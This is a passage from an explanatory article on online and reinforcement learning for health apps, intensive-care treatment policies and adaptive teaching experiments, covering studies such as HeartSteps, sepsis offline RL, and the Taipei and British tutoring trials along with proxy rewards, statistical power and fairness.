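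The second and third versions learned online, separately for each person. The reward for each decision was

ln(steps in the next 30 minutes) + estimated value of what follows

The second term, estimated from the first trial's data, accounts for delayed effects, such as a suggestion now making the person more likely to ignore the next one. A few hundred noisy observations per person would have been far too few to learn these effects from scratch. The estimate may have been wrong for the new participants, though, since they had mildly high blood pressure and the first group had been healthy.

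The same two versions also sent messages telling people to stand up and move around, and another algorithm spaced these out. The aim was an average of 1.5 messages a day, spread evenly over the times when a person had been sitting. The right probability of sending a message at each of these times depends on how many there will be. If a person will be sitting at 20 of the 48 decision times in a four-hour block, a probability of 0.5/20, or 2.5%, at each of those 20 times gives an average of half a message per block. The number of sitting times can't be known in advance, so the software has to adjust the probability as the day goes on.

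Meng, Dempsey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm*, checked how well this worked for 82 participants, using data from 166,742 moments when a participant was sitting and available. The algorithm met both aims on average across participants, but not for every participant. These results show how well the algorithm controlled the number of messages, but not whether the walking suggestions improved with learning.

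Lost data make the learning harder to check. In one HeartSteps deployment, the algorithm used estimates to make decisions when recent step counts hadn't arrived in time. The real counts later overwrote those estimates, and Ghosh and colleagues report that nobody can now reconstruct what data the algorithm had when it made those decisions. A server fault in early 2020 also stopped step counts from arriving for nearly two months.

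Knowledge from one trial can go out of date before the next. People in the second and third trials, in Seattle, walked most around midday. In the fourth, which began in Southern California in June 2020, they walked most in the early morning and late afternoon, perhaps because more of them worked from home. In *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) built simulated users that can be adjusted for such changes. They trained a model on data from about 1,500 people who wore activity trackers, refined it with earlier HeartSteps data, and then calibrated it to the new group. The model reproduced differences between participants better than simpler simulators did. They haven't yet tested whether it helps designers choose better algorithms.

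### Why the stakes have been low

Online learning is unusually well suited to the decisions Oralytics and HeartSteps make. Sending a reminder and not sending one are both acceptable, so randomising between them wrongs nobody. Each person supplies many results, each within minutes or hours, and anyone who finds the messages annoying can mute them. Other researchers have used online learning to encourage exercise, weight loss, taking medicines and giving up smoking, and most of these conditions hold there too. The main harm is that people get tired of the app and delete it.

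Learning can be hard even when the stakes are low. LowSalt4Life 2, an app for people with high blood pressure, can send a notification when someone arrives at a restaurant or grocery shop. The researchers had no practical way to measure immediately how much salt the person then bought or ate, so they rewarded the algorithm if the person opened the app within 30 minutes (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025, *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*). Someone who has learned to choose low-salt food may stop opening the app, and this success would be recorded as a failure. The algorithm might then send fewer messages late in the trial, which the researchers accepted partly because it would also annoy people less. Because people made only two to four such visits a week and the calculations took a lot of computation, the algorithm updated its policy for each person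 only after two months and again after four.

A similar error in intensive care could be fatal. A learner rewarded for raising blood pressure might do so with drug doses that damage other organs. The effects of its actions would also appear late, and it would have no harmless default action.

### Learning from intensive-care records

For these reasons, researchers who want software to recommend treatments in intensive care usually start from hospital records, which are plentiful and can be learned from without endangering anyone. Sepsis is again the usual test case, because doctors must keep adjusting fluids and blood-pressure drugs and disagree about the best amounts. Three problems with learning from records can make a bad treatment policy look excellent.

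Doctors often choose treatments for reasons that the records don't contain. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are severely ill and the other half mildly ill. Doctors can see the difference at the bedside, but nobody writes it down. Without a drug, 40% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones die. The drug cuts every patient's risk of death by a quarter. Doctors give it to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

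| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the drug | 500 | about 128 | 25.5% |
| Not given the drug | 500 | 80 | 16% |

A program trained only on this table will learn to avoid a drug that saves lives. More records of the same kind won't help, because they will contain the same bias. Oralytics doesn't have this problem, because it chose its prompts at random and recorded the odds.

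Treatments that doctors rarely tried cause a second problem. If ten patients got an unusual combination and none died, the observed death rate is zero, but the true rate could easily be as high as 25%. A program that searches thousands of combinations for the best result will tend to pick ones like this, where the patients were lucky. Overrating a treatment is then more dangerous than underrating it, because a program that learns only from records doesn't correct its estimate by trying the treatment, as a bandit rule does.

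The third problem is estimating how well a new policy would work before anyone uses it. One method finds the patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends and gives each of them a weight of

∏ (probability under the new policy / probability under the doctors' policy)

with one factor for every decision. With a decision every four hours for 72 hours, there are 18 factors. If doctors choose the recommended treatment half the time, only one patient in 262,144 will have followed the policy throughout. If they choose it 90% of the time, about 15% will have. So the estimate is reliable mainly for policies that hardly differ from what doctors already do. The usual alternative is to simulate patients with a model fitted to the records, which brings back the first two problems.

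### Staying close to the data

One remedy for the second problem is to consider only treatments that are common enough in the records. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, allow a treatment only if the probability that doctors would choose it for a similar patient meets a set minimum. Their system keeps learning while in use, and asks an expert when its internal estimates disagree. They tested it only on artificial patients.

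A series of ordinary treatments can still lead to a situation that appears nowhere in the records. Each dose of fluid may be normal for the patient's condition at the time, while the total over two days is more than any recorded patient received. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore restricts which conditions the software may lead a patient into, as well as which treatments it may choose.

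1. Train a "guardian", a program that judges whether a combination of condition and treatment resembles those in the records.
2. Fit a model that predicts how each treatment changes a patient's condition.
3. Add safety constraints. In the sepsis test, these concern blood oxygen below 92% and low urine output, a sign of failing kidneys.
4. Search for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that meet the constraints and seldom leave the region the guardian accepts.

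The study applied its method to 18,923 intensive-care stays, with a reward that rises as a patient's organs recover. Without the guardian, the policy strayed far from the records and had an average reward of 7.7, compared with 73.5 for the doctors. With the guardian, the average reward was 111, and estimated mortality was 1.4%, compared with 6.3% under the doctors' decisions.

No patient has received this treatment policy, and there are strong reasons to doubt the 78%. The policy agreed with the doctors' decisions only about 55% of the time. If agreement at each step were independent, we would expect fewer than one of the 18,923 patients to have followed it for all 18 steps, so the 78% depends almost entirely on the model. Yan and colleagues prove a bound on the model's error, but the amount of data it requires grows extremely fast with the number of measurements. One term in the bound, √(ln(1/δ)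 / (N h²⁸)), would need to be well below 1 for the bound to be informative. With 13 measurements, two treatments and at most 340,000 recorded steps, that term is about 49 when δ is 5% and the smoothing width h is 0.5.

The guardian also does not correct for hidden reasons for treatment. In the 1,000-patient example, giving the drug and withholding it are both common, so the guardian would accept either, and the program would still learn to withhold it. The result is good evidence that policies learned from records should stay close to those records. A randomised trial comparing the fixed policy with ordinary care is needed to find out whether this one would save lives.

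### What regulators allow

In the United States, a company usually needs the FDA's permission before it makes a significant change to a medical device, which would rule out software that changes every week. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the company will make and test them, and assesses their risks. The company can then make those changes without a new application, or have the software make them automatically, as long as the device keeps its intended use. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

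The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. A system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment for changes the company specified at the first one. The company must also reduce the risk that biased outputs distort the data the system learns from later. As passed in 2024, the Act applies these rules to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2028. Apps that only encourage healthy habits often fall outside medical-device law on both sides of the Atlantic, which is another reason online learning has started in these apps.

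Both sets of rules suit software that improves in planned steps better than software that explores. Giving some patients a dose that looks worse in order to learn from it would normally count as research, which needs ethics approval and informed consent. The Oralytics trial had both. A company would also have to show that each new policy passes the tests in its plan. It can test a reminder app with a quick randomised comparison, but for a sepsis policy it would have to rely on old records, despite their problems, or run another trial.

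## What happens when a learning system experiments on students?

Like a health app, teaching software chooses what to do next, such as which hint to show, which problem to set or how to explain an idea, and it can learn from every answer. A poor choice rarely injures anyone, but it can waste weeks of students' study time or discourage them into dropping the subject. It can also leave them without the knowledge they need for later lessons. A student who never properly learns fractions will struggle with algebra two years later, even if the algebra lessons are excellent.

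This harm is hard to see, because a student the software has taught badly looks much like one who finds the subject difficult. No record shows how the same student would have done with other lessons. The result that matters, such as an exam grade, also arrives months after the software chooses a lesson, so the software usually learns from something it can observe within minutes, such as the student's next answer.

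### When practice scores mislead

A trial in a large Turkish high school showed that a quick signal can be badly misleading. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes how nearly a thousand maths students received different kinds of help with practice problems. The trial took place in about fifty classes in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15% of the semester's material, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group had only textbooks and notes, another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor, which had instructions meant to protect learning. All the students later took an exam without a chatbot.

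| Help during practice | Practice grades, compared with textbooks only | Later exam grades, compared with textbooks only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | harm largely avoided |

Bastani and colleagues found that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice and then did worse on their own. The chatbots ran on GPT-4. Current models solve school maths far more reliably, but a student who copies a correct answer still gets no practice.

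Suppose a school had let a bandit algorithm assign students to textbooks or GPT Base, with correct practice answers as the reward. If students with textbooks solve 30% of practice problems, a 48% improvement means students with GPT Base solve about 44%. For a gap of this size and 1,000 students, the Lai–Robbins formula implies that the algorithm would have assigned about 160 students to textbooks and 840 to GPT Base, whereas an ordinary experiment with an equal split would have assigned 500 to each. The algorithm would therefore have harmed about two thirds more students, even though its regret, measured in practice answers, would have been low.

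If GPT Tutor had been a third option, the algorithm would have chosen it, because its practice scores were the highest. This would have avoided most of the harm, but only because someone had included a safer chatbot. The practice scores would still have suggested an enormous gain in learning that the exam didn't show.

Musabirov, Zavaleta Bernuy and colleagues (2024), in *Opportunities for Adaptive Experiments to Enable Continuous Improvement in Computer Science Education*, recommend a reward that arrives right after the lesson, so that the algorithm can learn at every step. They add that the questions used to calculate the reward should correlate strongly with course results. This correlation is necessary but not enough. Students who do well in practice usually do well in exams too, and this can remain true within every group even if a chatbot raises everyone's practice scores and lowers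 their exam scores. Designers also need to know whether a change that improves the immediate reward improves later course results.

A quick signal can also get the direction of an effect right but exaggerate its size. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a British trial of online maths help that compared written hints with live chats with a human tutor. When students tried the same question again, 91% of those with a tutor got it right, compared with 65% of those with a hint. On the first question of the next topic, the figures were 61% and 56%, and the tutor's advantage shrank from 26 percentage points to less than 5.

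Using exam results as the reward would avoid these problems, but it would make learning very slow. An equal-odds experiment needs about 1,400 students to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.15 standard deviations, a realistic size for a good teaching change. A course with 200 students a year would need seven years to reach that number. Each year's students would also have finished the course before the software received any of their results. A short quiz taken without the chatbot a week after each lesson is a reasonable compromise, since it tests what students can do alone and the results still arrive in time to help them.

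### Benefit to students against proof

Even with a good reward, shifting students towards the version that seems to work better makes an experiment less informative, as it does in clinical trials. Rafferty, Ying and Williams (2019), in *Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments*, measured this loss of information by simulating experiments with two versions of a lesson. Each experiment had enough students for 80% power if every student had an equal chance of getting either version.

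| Assignment | Power, right-or-wrong outcomes | Power, outcomes on a scale |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | 80% | 80% |
| Thompson sampling | 57% | 49% |
| Thompson sampling, twice as many students | 79% | 69% |

When the two versions were equally good, the usual statistical test found a difference in 9.4% of experiments under Thompson sampling and 5.0% under equal odds. These false positives matter most when the supposed winner takes more of students' time. A writing exercise that adds five minutes to each of ten problems would take up more than 800 hours across a class of 1,000 students. The test favored the worse version in only 0.13% of experiments.

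Rafferty and colleagues found that, as with patients, a larger adaptive experiment can still give fewer people the worse version. If the versions have success rates of 45% and 55%, an equal-odds experiment needs about 785 students and gives about 392 of them the worse version before anyone can choose between the two. Thompson sampling shifts most students to the better version long before then. This only works with enough students, though, and few courses have 1,570 students.

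An optimistic prior also helps, because early results lower the algorithm's estimate for whichever version it has tried, so it tries the other next. Across all the sample sizes tested, power was 68% with an optimistic prior, 62% with a neutral one and 53% with a pessimistic one, and the benefit to students differed little. In models built from ten earlier educational experiments, the loss of power was less severe than in the main simulations.

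### Favouring an email for no good reason

In two field experiments with reminder emails, the options hardly differed. Yanez, Liut and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Students' Engagement to Reminder Emails Through Multi-Armed Bandits*, tested three subject lines on about 1,100 students during a 13-week programming course. The reward was whether a student opened the email. After four weeks of equal odds, half the students stayed on equal odds, a quarter moved to Thompson sampling, and the rest moved to a version that also learned from the equal-odds group.

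Under equal odds, students opened 60.6%, 58.0% and 58.5% of emails with the three subject lines, differences that weren't statistically significant after correction for three comparisons. Thompson sampling still strongly favoured the first line for several weeks. By the end, that line had gone out in 3,217 of the 7,128 emails in the algorithm's data, which included the four weeks of equal odds. Its open rate in those data was 60.1%, slightly below the other two lines' 60.6% and 60.4%. The version with extra data used the first line even more, for about half its emails, although the researchers had hoped it would keep the groups more balanced.

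Zavaleta-Bernuy, Zheng and colleagues (2022) got a similar result in *Using Adaptive Experiments to Rapidly Help Students*, which tested four versions of an email asking students to click on a homework link. About 19% clicked, and the click rates for the four versions were within two percentage points of one another. In each of the last two weeks, Thompson sampling sent one version to far more students than the others, but it was a different version each week.

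Favouring one of several equally good emails harms nobody, but a teacher may take the algorithm's choice as evidence that the email is better and use it in later courses. Yanez and colleagues also warn that, in a riskier experiment, the algorithm could assign most students to the worst option because it did well early by chance. Opening an email is a weak sign of learning, and they found no significant link between opening the reminders and starting homework earlier.

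Open rates also seemed to drift from week to week, perhaps because of tests and deadlines. *Adversarial bandits for drawing generalizable conclusions in non-adversarial experiments*, by Yang, Zhang and Rafferty, examines alternative algorithms for education that don't assume fixed success rates.

### Mixing equal and adaptive assignment

The simplest safeguard is to give some students an equal chance of getting each version throughout, as both email experiments did. These students' results give a fair comparison whatever the algorithm does with the others. But when one version is much better, many of them keep getting the worse one after the answer is clear.

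*Algorithm for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward* (Li, Nogas and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that varies the share according to the evidence. The teacher first chooses a difference that would be too small to matter much during the experiment, say 12.5 percentage points. The algorithm then works as follows for each student.

1. It draws a success rate for each version from the posterior.
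2. If the two draws differ by less than 12.5 points, it assigns the student by a coin toss.
3. Otherwise it makes new draws and gives the student the version with the higher one, as in Thompson sampling.

Suppose one version has worked for four of ten students and the other for six of ten. With flat priors, there is about a one-in-three chance that the algorithm chooses the next student's version by coin flip. Overall, that student has about a 70% chance of getting the version that has done better so far, compared with 80% under plain Thompson sampling.

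The researchers simulated an experiment with 785 students, based on a real course. Only one of the two versions included a prompt for students to explain their answer to a question before they went on to the next. The reward was a correct answer to the next question.

| Success rates | Result | Equal odds | Thompson sampling | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | False positives | 5% | 13% | 7% |
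| 55% and 45% | Power | 80% | 56% | 79% |
| | Students given the better version | 393 | 678 | 541 |
| | Correct answers | 393 | 421 | 407 |
| 60% and 40% | Power | 100% | 99% | 99.7% |
| | Students given the better version | 393 | 746 | 698 |
| | Correct answers | 393 | 463 | 455 |

With a gap of ten points, the mixed design keeps nearly all the power of equal odds and gets half the extra correct answers that Thompson sampling gets. With a gap of twenty points, it gets almost all of those extra answers. For an ordinary course, this is better than either pure method. But as Li and colleagues point out, the design helps less when a version has bad early luck, because the gap then looks large and the algorithm tosses the coin less often.

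### Lessons from a shared platform

Most teachers can't build an experiment like this themselves. *Platform-based Adaptive Experimental Research in Education* (Musabirov, Reza and colleagues, 2025) reports lessons from a two-year project to supply the software as a shared service. The project won the grand prize in a competition run by the XPRIZE foundation. In XPRIZE's *Learning + Society*, the team reports experience with over 150 field experiments involving more than 300,000 learners between 2013 and 2024.

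The most useful lesson is to repeat experiments, which is a good remedy for the false positives that adaptive assignment produces. If two versions are equally good and the false-positive rate is 9.4%, the chance of finding the same false winner in two independent experiments is about 0.4%. In an earlier version of the paper, Musabirov and colleagues describe how the platform let them set up adaptive experiments quickly and complete five systematic replications within 30 days. *E-TRIALS* (Siedahmed, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes another free tool for running randomised trials in school learning software. But a shared platform also makes it easy to repeat a poor choice of reward. For example, if five replications had all used practice scores as the reward, they could all have favoured GPT Base.

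### The Taipei trial

The best evidence that adaptive teaching can improve a final exam comes from a Python course in Taipei. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month programme that enrolled 1,047 students at ten high schools in 2025. All the students had the same lessons and chatbot. Half worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while software chose the difficulty of each problem for the others.

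The software modelled how much effort a student needed to solve a standard problem. If a student solved a problem of difficulty a, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard), the model predicted that this effort would fall according to

new effort = c + (old effort − c) × exp(−τ(1.2 + a))

where c is the lowest effort the student will ever reach and τ is the student's learning speed. The researchers set up the model using data from an earlier pilot. For each student, the software started with a prior over c, τ and the starting effort, then updated it after every problem. The evidence was the number of serious attempts the student made, which a language model counted so that corrected typing errors wouldn't inflate it.

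For example, an update could begin with a student whose starting effort is 4 and whose c is 1, and who is equally likely to be a fast learner (τ = 0.5) or a slow one (τ = 0.1).

1. The software sets a medium problem. The model predicts an average of about 3.6 serious attempts for a fast learner and 6.1 for a slow one.
2. The student makes six attempts. This is about twice as likely for a slow learner, so the probability that the student is slow rises from 50% to 66%.
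3. The software simulates the next ten problems for each possible difficulty and chooses the difficulty with the highest predicted score.

The score in step 3 was a proxy the researchers designed by hand. It gave full marks when a problem's difficulty matched the level they thought right for the student's current skill, and took off a quarter of a mark for each level of mismatch. The software never learned from exam results. When the researchers trained a different algorithm in simulation with the same score, it learned to set the hardest problems every time, and they had to change the penalties. The proxy therefore needed an independent test, and the trial used a final exam taken on paper without digital devices.

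Students given the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Chung and colleagues write that, by some estimates, this equals six to nine months of schooling. That comparison is shaky because it applies typical yearly gains in general skills to an exam for a new programming course.

The size of the gain is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.28. If the true gain is 0.15, a trial of this size would produce a significant result only slightly more than half the time, and significant results from trials with so little power tend to be overestimates. The analysis covers 770 students and excludes 94 who didn't complete the exam, 29 whom staff flagged for cheating and 154 in their final year. The reason for excluding the final-year students is sensible, since technical delays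 meant the software was active for only about half of their shortened course. With them included, the gain falls to about 0.11 and is no longer statistically significant. The trial is good evidence of a benefit, but the result should be confirmed in a second trial.

In the main trial, the software did not deliberately explore, because it always set the difficulty with the highest estimated value. It learned about each student from problems it would have chosen anyway, and from the fourth module on it also used data from earlier modules to predict who would learn quickly. Students in both groups had to solve at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in every module, which limited how far a mistaken estimate could hold anyone back.

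The deliberate exploration took place in the pilot, a two-month summer course with 52 students. Half of them got problems of random difficulty until the midterm exam, and then the groups swapped. The main trial avoided exploration and based difficulty on how each student was doing, so its data couldn't show whether harder problems helped by themselves. To examine that question, the researchers had to go back to 28 students from the pilot, too few for a firm answer.

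### A tutor who checks every message

The Taipei software could act without supervision because it had only four choices, all of them acceptable. A chatbot can write anything, so the British trial had people review its messages. The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools. When a student who had been assigned a live chat got a question wrong, the platform chose at random between a human tutor and LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. One of 17 tutors read each message that LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it before the student saw it.

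The tutors approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged or with a one- or two-character edit. A later review of the drafts they had changed found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The tutors' most common reason for editing was pace, at 44% of edits. LearnLM tended to keep asking probing questions after a student had understood and wanted to move on. An automatic check for false or dangerous content would miss this problem, even though frustrating students is one of the main ways teaching software can put them off a subject.

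On the first question of the next topic, students who had chatted with LearnLM answered correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points, so LearnLM may have had no advantage. The trial also can't show how students would have done without the tutors' edits. LearnLM didn't learn from the students, so the trial tested a fixed system under supervision rather than one that explores.

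Checking every message takes tutors less time than writing each one. In a survey after the trial, 82% of the tutors said LearnLM's most useful feature was that it let them support several students at once. With software that does explore, the same checks would let a tutor stop a bad experiment before it reached a student. Checking works better for visible faults, such as a wrong answer or an impatient tone, than for harm that develops slowly. A tutor who approved each helpful reply from GPT Base might not have noticed that the student was learning less.

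### Which students bear the cost?

A policy that is best on average can fail a minority of students. Suppose 80% of a class is confident with fractions and 20% is struggling. A short hint helps 70% of the confident students and 40% of the struggling ones, while a worked example helps 60% of both groups. The short hint has the higher average, 64% against 60%, so an ordinary bandit algorithm will end up choosing it. The success rate for struggling students is then 20 percentage points lower than it would be with the worked example, and the average doesn't show this loss.

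A contextual bandit, which uses data on each student's group, could give each group what suits it and raise the average to 68%. In simulations reported in *Balancing Student Success and Inferring Personalized Effects in Dynamic Experiments*, contextual bandits improved outcomes for every subgroup. But small groups supply little data. In a class of 30, only six students would be struggling, so the software would have to pool results from many classes. It also needs data on who is struggling, which a school may not record or may have good reasons not to share.

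Gains can also be uneven. In Taipei, beginners with the adaptive sequence gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. This helped narrow the gap between the two groups, but the same average gain would have widened it if the more experienced students had benefited instead.

The order in which students arrive can make these problems worse. Keen students often do their homework first, so the software experiments mostly on them and uses their results to choose what everyone else gets. In the fractions example, if the confident students finish early, the software may have settled on the short hint before a struggling student logs in. Rafferty and colleagues found that false positives rise when weaker students take part first, and advise caution whenever students can choose when to join. Musabirov and colleagues suggest a burn-in, which helps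 only if it lasts until the latecomers arrive.

Early cohorts also bear a burden that benefits later ones. In Taipei, the pilot students' work on random problems prepared the software for the 523 students who later got the adaptive sequence. The swap at the midterm shared this burden among the pilot students, but the researchers could then draw conclusions only from the data collected before it. Schools have one remedy that doctors often lack. If an experiment shows that one lesson was better, the school can offer it afterwards to the students who missed it, though this takes some of their time.

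Proper consent is harder to obtain from schoolchildren than from adult patients. Schoolchildren have to be in class, and the person who invites them to take part may be the teacher who grades them. Students gave informed consent in both the Taipei and British trials. In Taipei, teachers recruited the students, and the organisers didn't tell students the details of the random assignment. The final exam also counted towards a certificate that students could use in college applications, so a worse sequence of problems could have had consequences beyond the course.

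Rules often treat teaching experiments as low-risk. The University of Pennsylvania's ethics board gave the Taipei trial exempt status under US rules for research on normal educational practices that are unlikely to harm students' learning. That was reasonable for a choice between two sequences of ordinary problems. The risk is much harder to judge when software will change its own teaching during the experiment, and few people would have predicted that GPT Base would lower exam grades. The EU AI Act is stricter and classes software as high-risk if it evaluates students' learning in order to steer that learning. Whatever the law requires, a school can tell students and parents that the software will try different methods, let them choose the standard lessons instead, and set a date in advance for checking each student group's results on an unassisted test.
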